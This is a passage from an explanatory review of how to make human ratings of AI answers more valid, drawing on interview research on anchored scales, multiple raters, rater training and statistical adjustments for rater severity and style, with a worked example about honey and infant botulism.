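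The improvement is encouraging but smaller than it looks. Guessing would give 50%, and because the debate group started about ten points lower than the other group, the two finished only about nine points apart. Jain and colleagues also tried a short debate and found that it neither helped nor harmed raters, who may have ignored it because it contained so much text. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, arguments for both answers did not improve accuracy overall but seemed to help when the model was wrong, so they could still be worth using in a safety check.

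A written critique points raters to possible faults but also exposes them all to the same influence. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers read the same AI critique of a scientific paper and gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four may have agreed more closely because the critique was right or because it anchored them all, and a developer cannot tell which from their agreement alone.

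Tools that help people look for faults themselves may carry less of this risk. In *ExCritique* (2026), people who used an interactive display to inspect AI-written explanations found more problematic ones in a short session than people with a simpler tool. However, they were checking many explanations at once rather than judging one answer in depth.

These experiments show that an assistant can lead raters to make mistakes, but not whether its fluency is the reason. None of them compared plain and polished versions of the same criticism. A developer could do this by applying the word swaps from the experiment on confident wording to critiques. Some of the critiques should be wrong, and a control group should work without any, as in the labelling experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025).

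Until someone runs such a test, it is safer for the assistant to find evidence and leave the verdict to the rater. Jain and colleagues also cite research in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. For the honey question, a rater could record a first score, read the paragraph on honey in a paediatric guideline, and change the score if the paragraph contradicts it.

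## Writing anchored scales and scoring each criterion separately

A rater who has read the guideline on honey still has to turn what they found into a number. Wiesner (1992), in *The Contributions of Job Relevance, Timing, and Rating Scale*, warned that interviewers often disagree about what the numbers mean on a plain scale from 1 for "poor" to 5 for "excellent", so one person's 4 may be another's 2. An anchored rating scale describes or gives examples of what earns each score, so raters can compare the answer with a written standard instead of their own idea of "good".

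### How to make an anchored scale

The psychologists Smith and Kendall published the standard method in 1963. Byerly (2021), in *Will the Number of Behavioral Anchors Increase Rater Accuracy in Performance Evaluations*, describes five steps:

1. People who know the work collect critical incidents, as they do when looking for criteria.
2. The developers of the scale group the incidents under a few criteria and define each criterion.
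3. A panel of experts sorts the incidents back under the criteria, a step called retranslation. The developers discard any incident that too few experts put in the same place.
4. The same experts rate how good or bad the performance in each incident is. The developers usually discard an incident if the standard deviation of its ratings is above 1.5 on a seven-point scale, which is equivalent to about 1.0 on a five-point scale.
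5. The developers choose anchors from the remaining incidents and place each one according to its average rating.

Sorting and rating catch problems that the people who wrote the scale would probably miss. If an answer puts a correct warning after six paragraphs on nutrition, some experts may sort that answer under communication and others under completeness. The developer should then drop the example or define the two criteria more clearly.

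Disagreement about what a criterion means can be hard to notice from the average rating. Suppose six paediatricians rate the factual accuracy of an answer that only tells the parent to ask a doctor. Three give it 5 because it makes no false claims, two give it 1 because it makes no true claims, and one gives it 3. The average of 3.3 makes the answer look like a good example of middling accuracy, but the standard deviation of about 2.0 shows that the experts don't agree on what accuracy means here. The developer needs a rule for answers that make no factual claims.

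Some criteria are too vague to anchor. Wiesner left one combination out of his experiment because he thought nobody could write a meaningful scoring guide for questions such as "What are your hobbies?" A criterion such as "trustworthy" would be just as hard to anchor.

Scales made this way often lack anchors in the middle. Byerly cites two reasons from research by Hauenstein and colleagues: people tend to supply extreme incidents, and experts agree less about average performance, so average examples more often fail the test for agreement. An AI developer can make middling examples by changing one claim in a correct answer.

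Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues (2017) describe the whole process as slow and expensive in *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales*. To test a cheaper source of examples, they put 12 interview questions about social skills to 68 people online, and the responses were good enough to make scales from. AI developers already have plenty of real answers, so their main cost would be the experts' time.

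### What anchors did for interviews

*Asking applicants what they would do versus what they did do* (Taylor and Small, 2002) combined earlier studies of structured interviews. Levashina and colleagues report its results for 19 studies of interviews about past behaviour. Interview scores correlated .35 with job performance when interviewers used anchored scales and .26 when they didn't. Reliability between interviewers was .77 with anchored scales and .73 without. These correlations mean that the higher scorer of two applicants would be the better worker about 61% of the time with anchored scales and 58% without.

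More consistent scoring explains little of that gain. Researchers use a square-root rule to correct for disagreement between supervisors. By the same rule, raising reliability from .73 to .77 should multiply validity by √(.77 ÷ .73), or about 1.03, which takes it only from .26 to .27. Levashina and colleagues suggest that anchors may also make ratings more relevant to the job, because they describe things people do at work. But the gain comes from comparing different studies, and researchers who wrote anchors may also have asked better questions or trained their interviewers more, which could account for much of the remaining difference.

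Wiesner's experiment avoids this problem because he assigned raters to scales at random. Ninety social-work students each watched one of three videotaped interviews with recently hired caseworkers. When the questions were relevant to the job, some students scored the answers with a guide containing sample answers and others used a plain five-point scale. Wiesner expected the guide to work better, and he reports that the type of scale significantly affected reliability and validity. But he measured validity against supervisors' ratings of only three caseworkers, so this test shows little more than whether the students' scores put those three in the right order.

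Outside interviews, Ohland, Layton and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Behavioral Anchors on Peer Evaluation Reliability*, found that anchors made engineering students' ratings of each other more consistent. The benefit may shrink when people borrow a scale. In *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* (1974), supervisors at two large hospitals rated nurses on Smith and Kendall's scale and on a simpler numbered one. With Smith and Kendall's scale, supervisors agreed only slightly more and were only slightly more confident in their ratings. A developer that adopts another company's anchors should at least have its own experts sort and rate them again.

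The review by Levashina and colleagues describes two further results. Maurer (2002) found that anchored scales improved agreement and accuracy, and that job experts using them rated no better than people without expertise. That is encouraging for developers who can't afford experts, but raters can't use an anchor to check whether a medical claim is true. Reilly and colleagues (2006) found that anchored scales reduced bias related to candidates' disabilities. A five-point scale with an anchor at every point protected ratings from this bias better than one with anchors only at the top and bottom, or with none. This result is the closest to presentation effects, because interviewers were reacting to something that should not have affected the score.

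### Choosing the points and the wording

The middle anchor may provide most of the benefit of extra anchors. In *Does Defining More Anchors on Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales Increase Rater Accuracy* (Iseral, 2020), crowd workers watched a candidate interview for a professorship. Scales with five anchors led to less overrating and underrating than scales with three, but accuracy did not differ significantly in any other way. Byerly compared people's ratings of six professors' teaching with experts' ratings and found no significant difference between three anchors and five. Neither experiment contradicts Reilly and colleagues, who measured bias and compared five anchors with two or none. Anchoring every point still seems sensible for rating AI, because delivery can more easily sway a rater who has to decide alone what a 2 or a 4 means.

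The range of numbers seems to matter less. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six AI models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement between the students' average scores and the models' with a statistic that is 1 when the scores are identical. Agreement was .853 on the 0–5 scale, .840 on the 0–100 scale and .805 on the 0–10 scale, so coarser scales did not always produce higher agreement. Raters could also use fractions, which makes even the 0–5 scale quite fine. The best range varied by task, and for open-ended chat questions it was 0–10.

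Li and colleagues measured agreement between students and models, which could have risen without the ratings becoming more valid if both groups rated confident answers higher. The models are also well behind those of late 2026. The experiment therefore gives only a mild reason to prefer a 0–5 scale. A stronger reason for a short scale is that every point needs a written anchor. Byerly also cites research in which reliability improved little beyond five points.

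Anchors can be descriptions ("the main advice is wrong") or examples ("a little honey is fine once your baby eats solid food"). Levashina and colleagues found no evidence on which works better. An example shows exactly what the developer has in mind, but a few examples can't cover every answer a model might give. A description covers more answers, but the rater has to decide whether it fits. A developer can write a general description for each score and add an example for each type of question.

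General anchors can work in interviews. In *Development of Standard Anchors for Scoring Generic Past-Behaviour Questions in Structured Interviews*, Carr, Alter and Green (1993) wrote anchors for a bank of 168 questions. Experts chose 12 of the questions for interviews with highway patrol sergeants, and the interview panels' average scores correlated .44 with performance. But there were only 32 sergeants, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about .1 to .7, and nobody compared these anchors with ones written specifically for the job.

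Longer anchors cover more cases and are more useful in training, but Levashina and colleagues warn that interviewers may tire of searching them and stop using them. Crowd workers who spend less than three minutes on a pair of answers are even less likely to read a paragraph for every score. They could study the long anchors in training and see only one line per scale point on the screen while rating.

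### How finely to score, and when

Scoring in more detail does not always help. *An empirical investigation of the relationship between multidimensional degree of structure* (Huffcutt, 1992) classified interview studies by how interviewers scored responses. Validity was highest when interviewers scored several specified criteria, and lower when they gave one overall rating or scored every response separately. This too is a comparison between studies, so the interviews may have differed in other ways.

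The nearest equivalent in rating AI would be to score every turn of a conversation or every sentence of an answer. Suppose answer A contained nine accurate, harmless sentences about feeding babies and one saying that honey is fine. If a rater gave the nine sentences 5 each and the dangerous one 1, the answer would average 4.6. Raters should still check each claim, but they should use what they find to give the whole answer one accuracy score.

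Wiesner also tested when interviewers should score. Some students rated each answer as they heard it, while others took notes and rated everything at the end. Timing significantly affected reliability and validity. Wiesner had argued for immediate scoring because people fill gaps in their memory with stereotypes and existing biases. Raters can reconcile this argument with Huffcutt's finding by recording evidence as they go without giving every response a final score. Memory matters little for a short written answer, which the rater can reread. For a spoken answer or a long conversation, a rater should note errors as they occur, or the final score may depend too much on how pleasant the assistant was.

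### A scale for factual accuracy

The scale below is for answers to parents' medical questions. "Main advice" means the direct answer to what the parent asked.

| Score | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Every factual claim agrees with the guideline or another reliable source | "Wait until the first birthday, because honey can carry spores that cause infant botulism." |
| 4 | The main advice and the reason for it are right, but a background detail is wrong | The same advice and reason, plus "Honey goes off within a year." |
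| 3 | The main advice is right, but the reason for it is wrong | "Wait until the first birthday, because most babies are allergic to honey." |
| 2 | The main advice is right in general, but the answer adds a false exception or other wrong advice | "Wait until the first birthday, unless you boil the honey first." |
| 1 | The main advice is wrong | "A little honey is fine once your baby eats solid food." |

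Raters also need a few rules:

- If two descriptions fit, give the lower score.
- If the answer makes no factual claims, mark it "not applicable".
- Don't take off points for missing information, which belongs under completeness.
- Ignore words that only show how sure the writer sounds. "I think honey is unsafe for babies" and "Honey is definitely unsafe for babies" make the same claim. The word "can" in "can carry spores" has to stay, because it is part of the fact.

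These anchors are a draft until a panel has sorted and rated them. For instance, parents' doctors might think a false exception is as bad as wrong main advice, in which case the bottom two points should merge.

On this scale, answer A gets a 1, however confident and warm it sounds. Answer B gets a 5 because it makes no false claims. Raters deduct points only on other scales for B's clumsy wording, its "I think" and any omissions.

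An unanchored overall score could turn out very differently. Suppose a rater would give answer A 5 for delivery and answer B 2, and their overall score is the average of accuracy and delivery. A rater who hasn't looked anything up might guess from the tone that answer A deserves 4 for accuracy and answer B 3. With these invented numbers, the scores are:

| Score | Did the rater check the facts? | Answer A | Answer B |
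|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, unanchored | Yes | 3 | 3.5 |
| Overall, unanchored | No | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Accuracy, anchored | Yes | 1 | 5 |
| Accuracy, anchored | No | 4 | 3 |

Even for the rater who checked, a four-point difference in accuracy becomes a half-point difference in the overall score. If that rater gave delivery more than four sevenths of the weight, answer A would win. Interviewers weight criteria very differently. Graves and Karren (1996), in *The Employee Selection Interview*, describe 29 recruiters at one company, all hiring for the same kind of job. They used five criteria in 13 different ways and recommended anywhere from 6% to 56% of applicants. Graves and Karren warn that a recruiter may give too much weight to conspicuous qualities, such as communication skills, and ignore job knowledge that is just as important but harder to see.

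The last row of the table shows that anchors don't help a rater who hasn't checked the facts. Someone who believes answer A will sincerely decide that the description for 4 or 5 fits. The rating form should therefore include a field for the sentence in the guideline that supports the final score.

### How anchors fail

A rater's judgment on one scale can still affect their scores on another. This halo effect may explain why raters in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues reported extra factual errors in irrelevant answers. Evidence on whether anchors reduce the effect is mixed. Byerly cites a 1973 study in which anchored scales produced less halo than scales that add up many items, and a 1974 study that found no format superior overall.

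A developer can make halo less likely by having raters score accuracy for a whole batch of answers before they start on communication. Answers A and B are also useful for training raters, because each is good on one criterion and poor on another. A rater who gives answer A the same score on every scale is not judging the criteria separately. But one false claim about honey should lower both accuracy and safety, so similar scores on two criteria are not always a sign of halo. A developer still has to test whether scoring several criteria makes ratings of AI outputs more valid.

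Sometimes anchors are worded so that presentation affects the score. If the description for 5 were "explains the correct advice clearly and with authority", answer B could never score a 5, and raters who marked it down for its tone would be following instructions. Levashina and colleagues note that some interview scales give high scores for naming a single suitable action, while others give them for more elaborate and sophisticated responses. Rewarding elaboration is fair if the employer wants to know how candidates reason, but on an accuracy scale it would give longer answers an unfair advantage.

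Examples can introduce the same bias less visibly. If the example for 5 is polished and the example for 1 is clumsy, raters may match answers to them by style. The developer should make all the examples similar in tone and length, or use a polished example for 1 and a clumsy one for 5.

Raters can also give too much weight to one detail that matches an anchor. In *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating* (1987), 180 people watched videotaped lectures and rated them on scales with examples of good or bad teaching. The examples came from the lectures but were not typical of them. Lecturers got higher scores when the scale mentioned one of their rare good moments and lower scores when it mentioned a rare bad one. The effect did not depend on whether people read the scale before or after watching, which suggests that the anchors changed what they remembered rather than what they noticed.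 A rater of AI answers might see botulism in the example for 5 and give a high score to any answer that mentions it, including one that says the risk ends when a baby starts solid food. If the problem is memory, rereading the answer would help. It would also help to make clear that the score depends on the description and that the example only illustrates it.

Finally, an answer can be bad in a way that no anchor describes. A model might give the right age for honey and then advise the parent to stop seeing a paediatrician who once got it wrong. The accuracy scale might not catch this, because the advice is more an opinion than a factual error. If the developer trains a model on the scores, training won't discourage faults that don't lower them. Raters therefore need a box for reporting serious problems that the scales miss, and somebody has to read these reports and add anchors for problems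 that recur.

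## Using several independent raters and combining their scores

Even with a good scale and the guideline open, raters make individual errors. Averaging reduces these, but only if the raters score an answer before they talk about it. Suppose five people are rating answer A, and one remarks that it sounds like something a paediatrician wrote. If the others then raise their scores, one person's mistake affects all five scores, and averaging can't remove it.

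*Beyond the Explicit* (2026), a collection of short videos labelled for implicit harm, kept its raters apart in this way. Ten people each labelled a share of the videos alone, then two colleagues in turn labelled the same share. Every video therefore had three independent labels before the team compared them and settled disagreements by vote. Discussion can still help after that, because a rater who found the paragraph on honey can show it to the others. But the developer should keep the scores from before the discussion, which show how far the raters agreed on their own.

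### How much averaging improves reliability

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the reliability of one rater, which is the correlation between two raters who score the same things separately. For interviews, the usual estimates of r come from a meta-analysis of 111 reliability figures by Conway, Jako and Goodman (1995). According to Judge, Higgins and Cable (2000), in *The Employment Interview*, they found an average of .59 for highly structured interviews with one interviewer and .37 for unstructured ones. Putting those figures into the formula gives:

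| Number of interviewers | Unstructured | Highly structured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .37 | .59 |
| 2 | .54 | .74 |
| 3 | .64 | .81 |
| 4 | .70 | .85 |
| 10 | .85 | .94 |

Each extra interviewer adds less than the one before, and it takes ten unstructured interviewers to reach the reliability of four structured ones.

Interviewers agree more when they sit on a panel together than when they meet the candidate separately. An updated meta-analysis, *Employment Interview Reliability*, found an average interrater reliability of .74 for panels and .44 for separate interviews. Panel members may influence each other, but they also hear the same answers, whereas a candidate in separate interviews may give one interviewer better answers than another.

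Raters who read the same AI answer are like a panel of interviewers who see the same interview. Their agreement shows how consistently people judge that one answer, not how consistently the model answers the question. A model might give bad advice about honey today and good advice tomorrow, so a developer comparing models may learn more by having a second answer rated than by adding a sixth rater.

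### Can more raters replace structure?

Schmidt and Zimmerman (2004) estimated that the average of three or four independent unstructured interviews predicts job performance as well as one structured interview. If the same holds for ratings of AI, a developer could hire more raters instead of developing scales and training raters.

A simple calculation roughly reproduces their estimate. When extra raters raise reliability, validity rises in proportion to the square root of reliability. Going from one interviewer to four in unstructured interviews raises reliability from .37 to .70, which multiplies validity by √(.70 ÷ .37), or about 1.38. In the 1994 data, the uncorrected correlations with job performance were .19 for unstructured interviews and .27 for structured ones. Three interviewers using unstructured interviews would reach .25 and four would reach .26, nearly as good as one structured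 interview.

The estimates by Sackett and colleagues, .19 and .42, lead to a different answer. Even an unlimited number of unstructured interviewers, with a perfectly reliable average, would only reach .19 ÷ √.37, or about .31, still below .42. On these figures, structure must do something besides reducing random error, such as getting interviewers to assess more relevant qualities or making them less easily charmed. Adding interviewers can't do either, because they would all still ask about the wrong things or be swayed by the same charm.

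### Why shared bias sets a limit

The three-part model of a rating from the start of this discussion (quality, weighted presentation and the rater's own error) shows where averaging stops helping. Suppose that across many answers quality has a variance of 1, the shared effect of presentation has a variance of 0.5, and each rater's own error has a variance of 1.5. Suppose also that the three are uncorrelated, so polished answers are no better or worse than plain ones. Averaging k raters divides the individual error by k and leaves the rest alone:

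validity = 1 ÷ √(1 + 0.5 + 1.5/k)

reliability = (1 + 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 1.5/k)

Validity here is the correlation between the average rating and true quality. The 0.5 is in the numerator of the reliability formula because all the raters respond to presentation in the same way, and the formula counts this as agreement.

Suppose anchored scales and fact-checking halve the weight raters give to presentation. Variance is proportional to the square of the weight, so the presentation term falls to a quarter of its size, from 0.5 to 0.125.

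| Raters | Validity, full weight | Reliability, full weight | Validity, half weight | Reliability, half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .58 | .50 | .62 | .43 |
| 5 | .75 | .83 | .84 | .79 |
| 20 | .80 | .95 | .91 | .94 |
| No limit | .82 | 1 | .94 | 1 |

When raters give presentation its full weight, adding more of them pushes reliability towards 1, but validity never passes .82. Five raters who give presentation half that weight reach .84, and four would reach .82. If quality and ratings follow bell curves, five raters who give presentation full weight would score the better of two answers higher about 77% of the time, an unlimited number of them 80%, and five who give it half the weight 82%.

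Averaging and structure therefore reduce different errors. With a single rater, halving the weight given to presentation barely helps, because most of the error is specific to that rater. It helps more once averaging across raters has removed most of that error.

Reliability also falls slightly when raters pay less attention to style, from .83 to .79 with five raters, because style was part of what they agreed about. A developer who chose between two rating forms by comparing agreement would therefore pick the one that lets style influence scores more.

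The same arithmetic shows how letting raters talk before they score can make their combined ratings less accurate. Suppose discussion turns a third of their individual error into shared error. With five raters, reliability rises from .83 to .91, while validity falls from .75 to .67. The developer would see that the raters agreed more but have no sign that validity had fallen.

These variances are invented, and halving the weight is optimistic. In interviews, structure lowered the correlation between self-presentation and ratings by only about a quarter to a third. If structure has a similar effect here, cutting the weight by 30% would bring five raters to about .80. Raters also differ in how much style sways them, and good answers are often better presented, so the real limit could be higher or lower than .82.

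### Training raters

Frame-of-reference training teaches raters to use a scale the same way. They score sample performances, compare their scores with those of experts, and discuss why the scores differ. Hartwell and Campion (2016), in *Getting on the Same Page*, cite earlier research in which this training made ratings more accurate and more consistent. They also describe a large organisation whose interviewers had 12 hours of training every September, including six hours of scoring videotaped interviews with the anchored scales.

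The organisation also sent its interviewers a yearly report showing their own average score, every other interviewer's average under a code number, and the overall average. Hartwell and Campion followed 118 interviewers through more than 20,000 interviews over four and a half years. After the first report, lenient interviewers lowered their average from 5.52 to 5.44 on a seven-point scale, and severe ones raised theirs from 5.20 to 5.23. These shifts were small, but larger than the drift towards the average that chance alone would produce. The correlation between two interviewers' scores for the same candidate rose from .85 to .89. Among interviewers who stayed throughout, it reached .92 after the second report and fell to .87 after the third.

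All the interviewers got the report, so there was no comparison group. The interviews also already had all fifteen components of structure, which left little to improve. Untrained crowd workers might change more.

To find out whether such changes matter, Hartwell and Campion simulated 100 interviewers and 9,576 ratings. Adding realistic amounts of harshness and leniency left the correlation between ratings and job performance at .41, and tripling the error lowered it only to .39. But the realistic amounts changed 9% of the people hired when the company took the top tenth of applicants, and 4% when it took the top half. For an AI developer, uneven harshness may therefore have little effect on the overall validity of thousands of ratings but still determine whether one answer passes a safety check.

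This kind of feedback has a serious weakness as a remedy for presentation effects because it treats the group's average as the right answer. If four raters give answer A a 4 for accuracy and the fifth looks up the guideline and gives it a 1, the careful rater will appear too severe in a report that compares averages. Feedback should compare raters' scores with gold labels instead.

Many AI projects already use some practice items. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a paper on safety classifiers, six students labelled the same 30 prompts to calibrate their use of the harm scale and find ambiguous cases before the researchers finalised the guidelines. This calibration gets raters to agree with each other, but it can't reveal a mistake they all make. *HarmThoughts* (2026), which presents a dataset of harmful reasoning by AI models, tested 12 candidates on telling similar labels apart and kept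 the eight who scored above 60%.

A test of whether candidates can look past style needs to include well-written wrong answers and badly written correct ones, like answers A and B. If all the well-written practice answers are correct, a candidate could pass by rewarding good writing.

A test for selecting raters also needs plenty of items. A rater who is right 70% of the time will usually score between 50% and 90% on a 20-item test, so a short test will reject some good raters and keep some poor ones. Research on interviewers has a similar problem. Judge and colleagues describe 62 interviewers who each conducted about 25 structured interviews, and infer vast differences in skill because the correlation between an interviewer's ratings and later job performance ranged from −.10 to .65. But with 25 interviews each, 62 equally skilled interviewers with a true correlation of .30 would produce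 a range about that wide by chance.

### Dropping inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues tested how results change when developers keep the raters who are most consistent with themselves, as they might if they have no gold labels. In the dataset they used, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100. They looked for cases where one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to prompts with similar meanings. One rater gave 100 to a request for help pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing.

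The typical rater gave conflicting scores to about a third of the similar pairs they saw, and neither demographics nor politics strongly predicted who would be inconsistent. The more consistent half of raters judged prompts to be more harmful, by an average of 13 points, so removing the inconsistent raters raised the harm scores. It also reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

That is a large change for what looks like routine data cleaning, and the data do not show whether the new verdicts were better. Inconsistent raters may be too permissive because they are not thinking about the harm. But part of the link between inconsistency and permissiveness may be arithmetic, since someone who gives nearly every prompt 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

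Checking raters for consistency is an even weaker way to filter out presentation effects. A rater who always believes the more confident answer will pass every consistency check, while one who usually looks things up but occasionally gets tired will fail some. A developer who filters raters should at least report the results with and without the filter, and have experts judge a sample of the verdicts that the filter changed.

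### Combining scores by a fixed rule

A developer can combine raters' scores mechanically, using a rule chosen in advance such as taking the mean, or by overall judgement, where a person looks at the scores and decides what they add up to. Conway, Jako and Goodman found that multiple ratings were useful when interviewers combined them mechanically, but found no evidence that they were useful when interviewers combined them by judgement. This doesn't show that judgement does harm, but judgement could waste the extra ratings. A project manager who reads answer A, likes it, and then sees accuracy scores of 1, 1, 4, 4 and 4 may dismiss the two low scores as mistakes, which would bring back the halo effect that separate scoring was supposed to control.

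The rule for combining scores has to suit the purpose. In the organisation that Hartwell and Campion studied, the final interview score was the plain average of three parts. For medical answers, a plain average across criteria would let a high score for warmth make up for dangerous advice, so a cap like the one in *AI Consilium* is better.

Combining raters' scores needs the same care. For answer A, the mean of those five scores is 2.8, but the median is 4, and a majority vote would pass the answer. Majority votes are a poor safety check when most raters miss the problem. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowd workers caught about one in ten of the wrong answers written in an authoritative style. If five such raters worked independently, there would be a 41% chance that at least one caught a given wrong answer, but less than a 1% chance that at least three did.

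A developer could therefore send an answer to an expert whenever any rater finds a source that contradicts it. This would cause more false alarms. If each rater wrongly flags 2% of good answers, five raters will together flag about 10%. Requiring the rater to quote the source should limit these false alarms and make the expert's check quick. The 41% is a best case, because raters who share a bias tend to miss the same answers.

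### Adjusting for harsh and lenient raters

Averages are unfair when different people rate different outputs. If harsh raters happen to get most of one model's answers, that model will look worse than it is. Testing organisations handle this with the many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model that estimates the quality of the work and the severity of the raters at the same time. In words, its equation is:

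log(chance of score k ÷ chance of score k − 1) = quality of the output − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for score k

The left side is the log-odds of getting a particular score instead of the one just below it. Better outputs have higher odds of the higher score. Those odds are lower when the criterion is harder, the rater is harsher, or the step between the two scores is harder, as the step from 4 to 5 can be.

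Suppose an output has a quality of 2, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5 and the threshold for a 5 is 0.5. A rater of average severity (0) has log-odds of 1 for a 5 over a 4, so when choosing between the two, they give a 5 about 73% of the time. A rater with a severity of 1 has log-odds of 0 and gives a 5 half the time. The model estimates all these values by finding the ones that best fit thousands of scores. It can also estimate separate thresholds for each rater, which shows which raters overuse the middle of the scale.

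Combining scores from several raters only works if the raters score some of the same outputs. If one group scores only model X and another scores only model Y, no calculation can separate the effect of a harsh group from that of a bad model. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five ratings per output, assigned so that shared outputs link the raters.

They applied the model to 6,312 ratings that 15 raters had given OpenAI's news summaries. The summaries came from 19 sources, including AI models, human writers and the first three sentences of each article. Agreement between two raters ranged from .31 for coherence to .50 for factual accuracy, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. These figures understate how closely raters agreed, because so many of the scores were 7s. On accuracy, two raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time.

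The adjustment changed the rankings. By raw averages, the best AI model was T5, followed by a model trained on human-written summaries of the same kind of news. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both of them and above the human writers. One of those two had been scored by severe raters, including one who rarely gave scores far from the middle of the scale.

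Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reasonably call this a proof of concept. Many summaries had only one rater. The researchers also fitted the model separately to each source of summaries, because a version that included the source as an additional term could not produce stable estimates. This makes comparisons between sources less reliable. They had no gold labels to show that the new order was closer to the truth. The equation also has no term for presentation, so any preference for smooth prose that the raters share remains in the scores.

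### Adjusting for length and formatting

Public leaderboards do include such a term. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley–Terry model that turns votes into ratings:

log(odds that A beats B) = strength of A − strength of B + the sum of (weight × difference in each style feature)

The features were length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. The length feature was the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length, so 20 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) count for a lot when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens and for almost nothing when they have 500 and 520. The regression estimates the models' strengths and the features' weights together, so a model that wins mainly when its answers are longer gets less credit for those wins. With the adjustment,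 GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

Other leaderboards have adjusted for more features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes one that also adjusts for loading time, and Wu and colleagues included citations when they analysed clinicians' preferences. Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, tried adding emoji and tone, using another AI model to classify how positive each answer sounded. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes.

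The weights vary considerably between arenas. In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the weight for length was 0.238, about eight times that of any formatting feature. In *RSI Arena*, lists (0.29) and bold text (0.22) mattered more than length (0.17). Zilinskas and colleagues found that on the French arena, a typical difference in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and a typical difference in length with 8% higher odds. Users, languages and models differ between arenas, and the regression can't cleanly separate the effects of features that usually appear together, so a developer can't simply reuse another leaderboard's weights.

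An 11% increase in the odds would make the bolder answer win an otherwise even contest 52.6% of the time. This advantage is small in a single vote, but many models have similar ratings, and small advantages can reorder them. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting, length and language together, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places, including one that rose by 43 and another that fell by 48.

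Adjusting for length also penalises models whose answers are longer because they are more complete. In an extreme case, raters judge quality perfectly and ignore length, but quality and length have a correlation of .8. Removing everything that length can predict from the ratings would then lower their correlation with quality from 1 to √(1 − .8²), which is .6. Arenas use a less crude adjustment, because they also estimate each model's strength, but they can overcorrect for the same reason.

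*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows this happening with AI judges. On news summaries where people had given the longer ones higher quality scores, correcting for length lowered the judge's success rate at finding the best summaries from .52 to .43. On chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4, which also rewards detail, the rate fell from .58 to .52. The correction helped on a test where extra length was unrelated to quality.

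Evidence that an adjustment works can also be circular. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a similar correction for an automated leaderboard, which raised its correlation with Chatbot Arena's rankings from .93 to .98, according to *RainbowPO* (2024). The corrected leaderboard matched people's votes more closely, but those votes partly reward length themselves. Comparing the French arena's rankings with outside benchmarks avoids this circularity. Across 38 models, a broad index of capability correlated .72 with the raw ranking, .70 with the ranking adjusted for formatting, and .64 with the fully adjusted ranking. The drop from .72 to .70 could easily be chance, and the index doesn't measure everything people want from a chatbot.

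Gold labels can help developers tell bias from quality. *One Bias After Another* (2026), which deals with reward models, sets the sensible target that length should not affect the score when correctness is the same. To apply this to human ratings, a developer can take answers with the same gold label for accuracy and check whether the longer or bolder ones still get higher accuracy scores. If they do, the developer can subtract the difference. An experiment that changes only the style would measure the bias more directly.

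This works for factual accuracy, because an expert can determine whether the advice on honey is right. For overall helpfulness, the experts' labels would depend on how much detail they like. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, so readers can see which models' ranks change with the adjustment.

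## Testing whether a structured protocol makes ratings more valid

Most of the evidence for anchored scales and separate scoring comes from interviews, and people may rate AI answers differently from how they rate candidates. A few researchers have compared ways of rating machine outputs, but their comparisons don't settle whether a structured protocol protects ratings from presentation effects.

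### Separate scores for planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. There were six kinds of answer, each written at about 100 words and at about 50. One kind was correct, three had factual errors (one minor, several minor, or several major), and two had spelling mistakes or bad grammar. Wu and Aji edited the answers by hand when GPT-4 failed to make the requested mistakes.

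Crowd workers, GPT-4 and 20 experts compared the versions in pairs. The experts had a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country. The judges picked the better answer overall in one format and rated accuracy, helpfulness and language separately in the other. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, on which a 100-point lead again means winning about 64% of the time.

The hardest comparison for a careless judge is between a short correct answer and a long one with about three minor errors:

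| Judges | Overall: short and correct | Overall: long and flawed | Accuracy: short and correct | Accuracy: long and flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 970 | 1032 | 963 | 1036 |
| Experts | 1029 | 1024 | 1040 | 1044 |
| GPT-4 | 1096 | 1206 | 1158 | 993 |

Separate scoring changed which answer GPT-4 favored. Its ratings imply that it would choose the flawed answer about 65% of the time on overall quality but 28% on accuracy. The crowd workers would choose the flawed answer about 60% of the time in either format, even when asked which answer was more accurate.

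Length shows the same pattern. Among correct answers, GPT-4 rated the long version 386 points above the short one overall but only 42 points above it on accuracy. The gap was 121 points overall and 93 on accuracy for crowd workers, and 133 overall and 140 on accuracy for experts.

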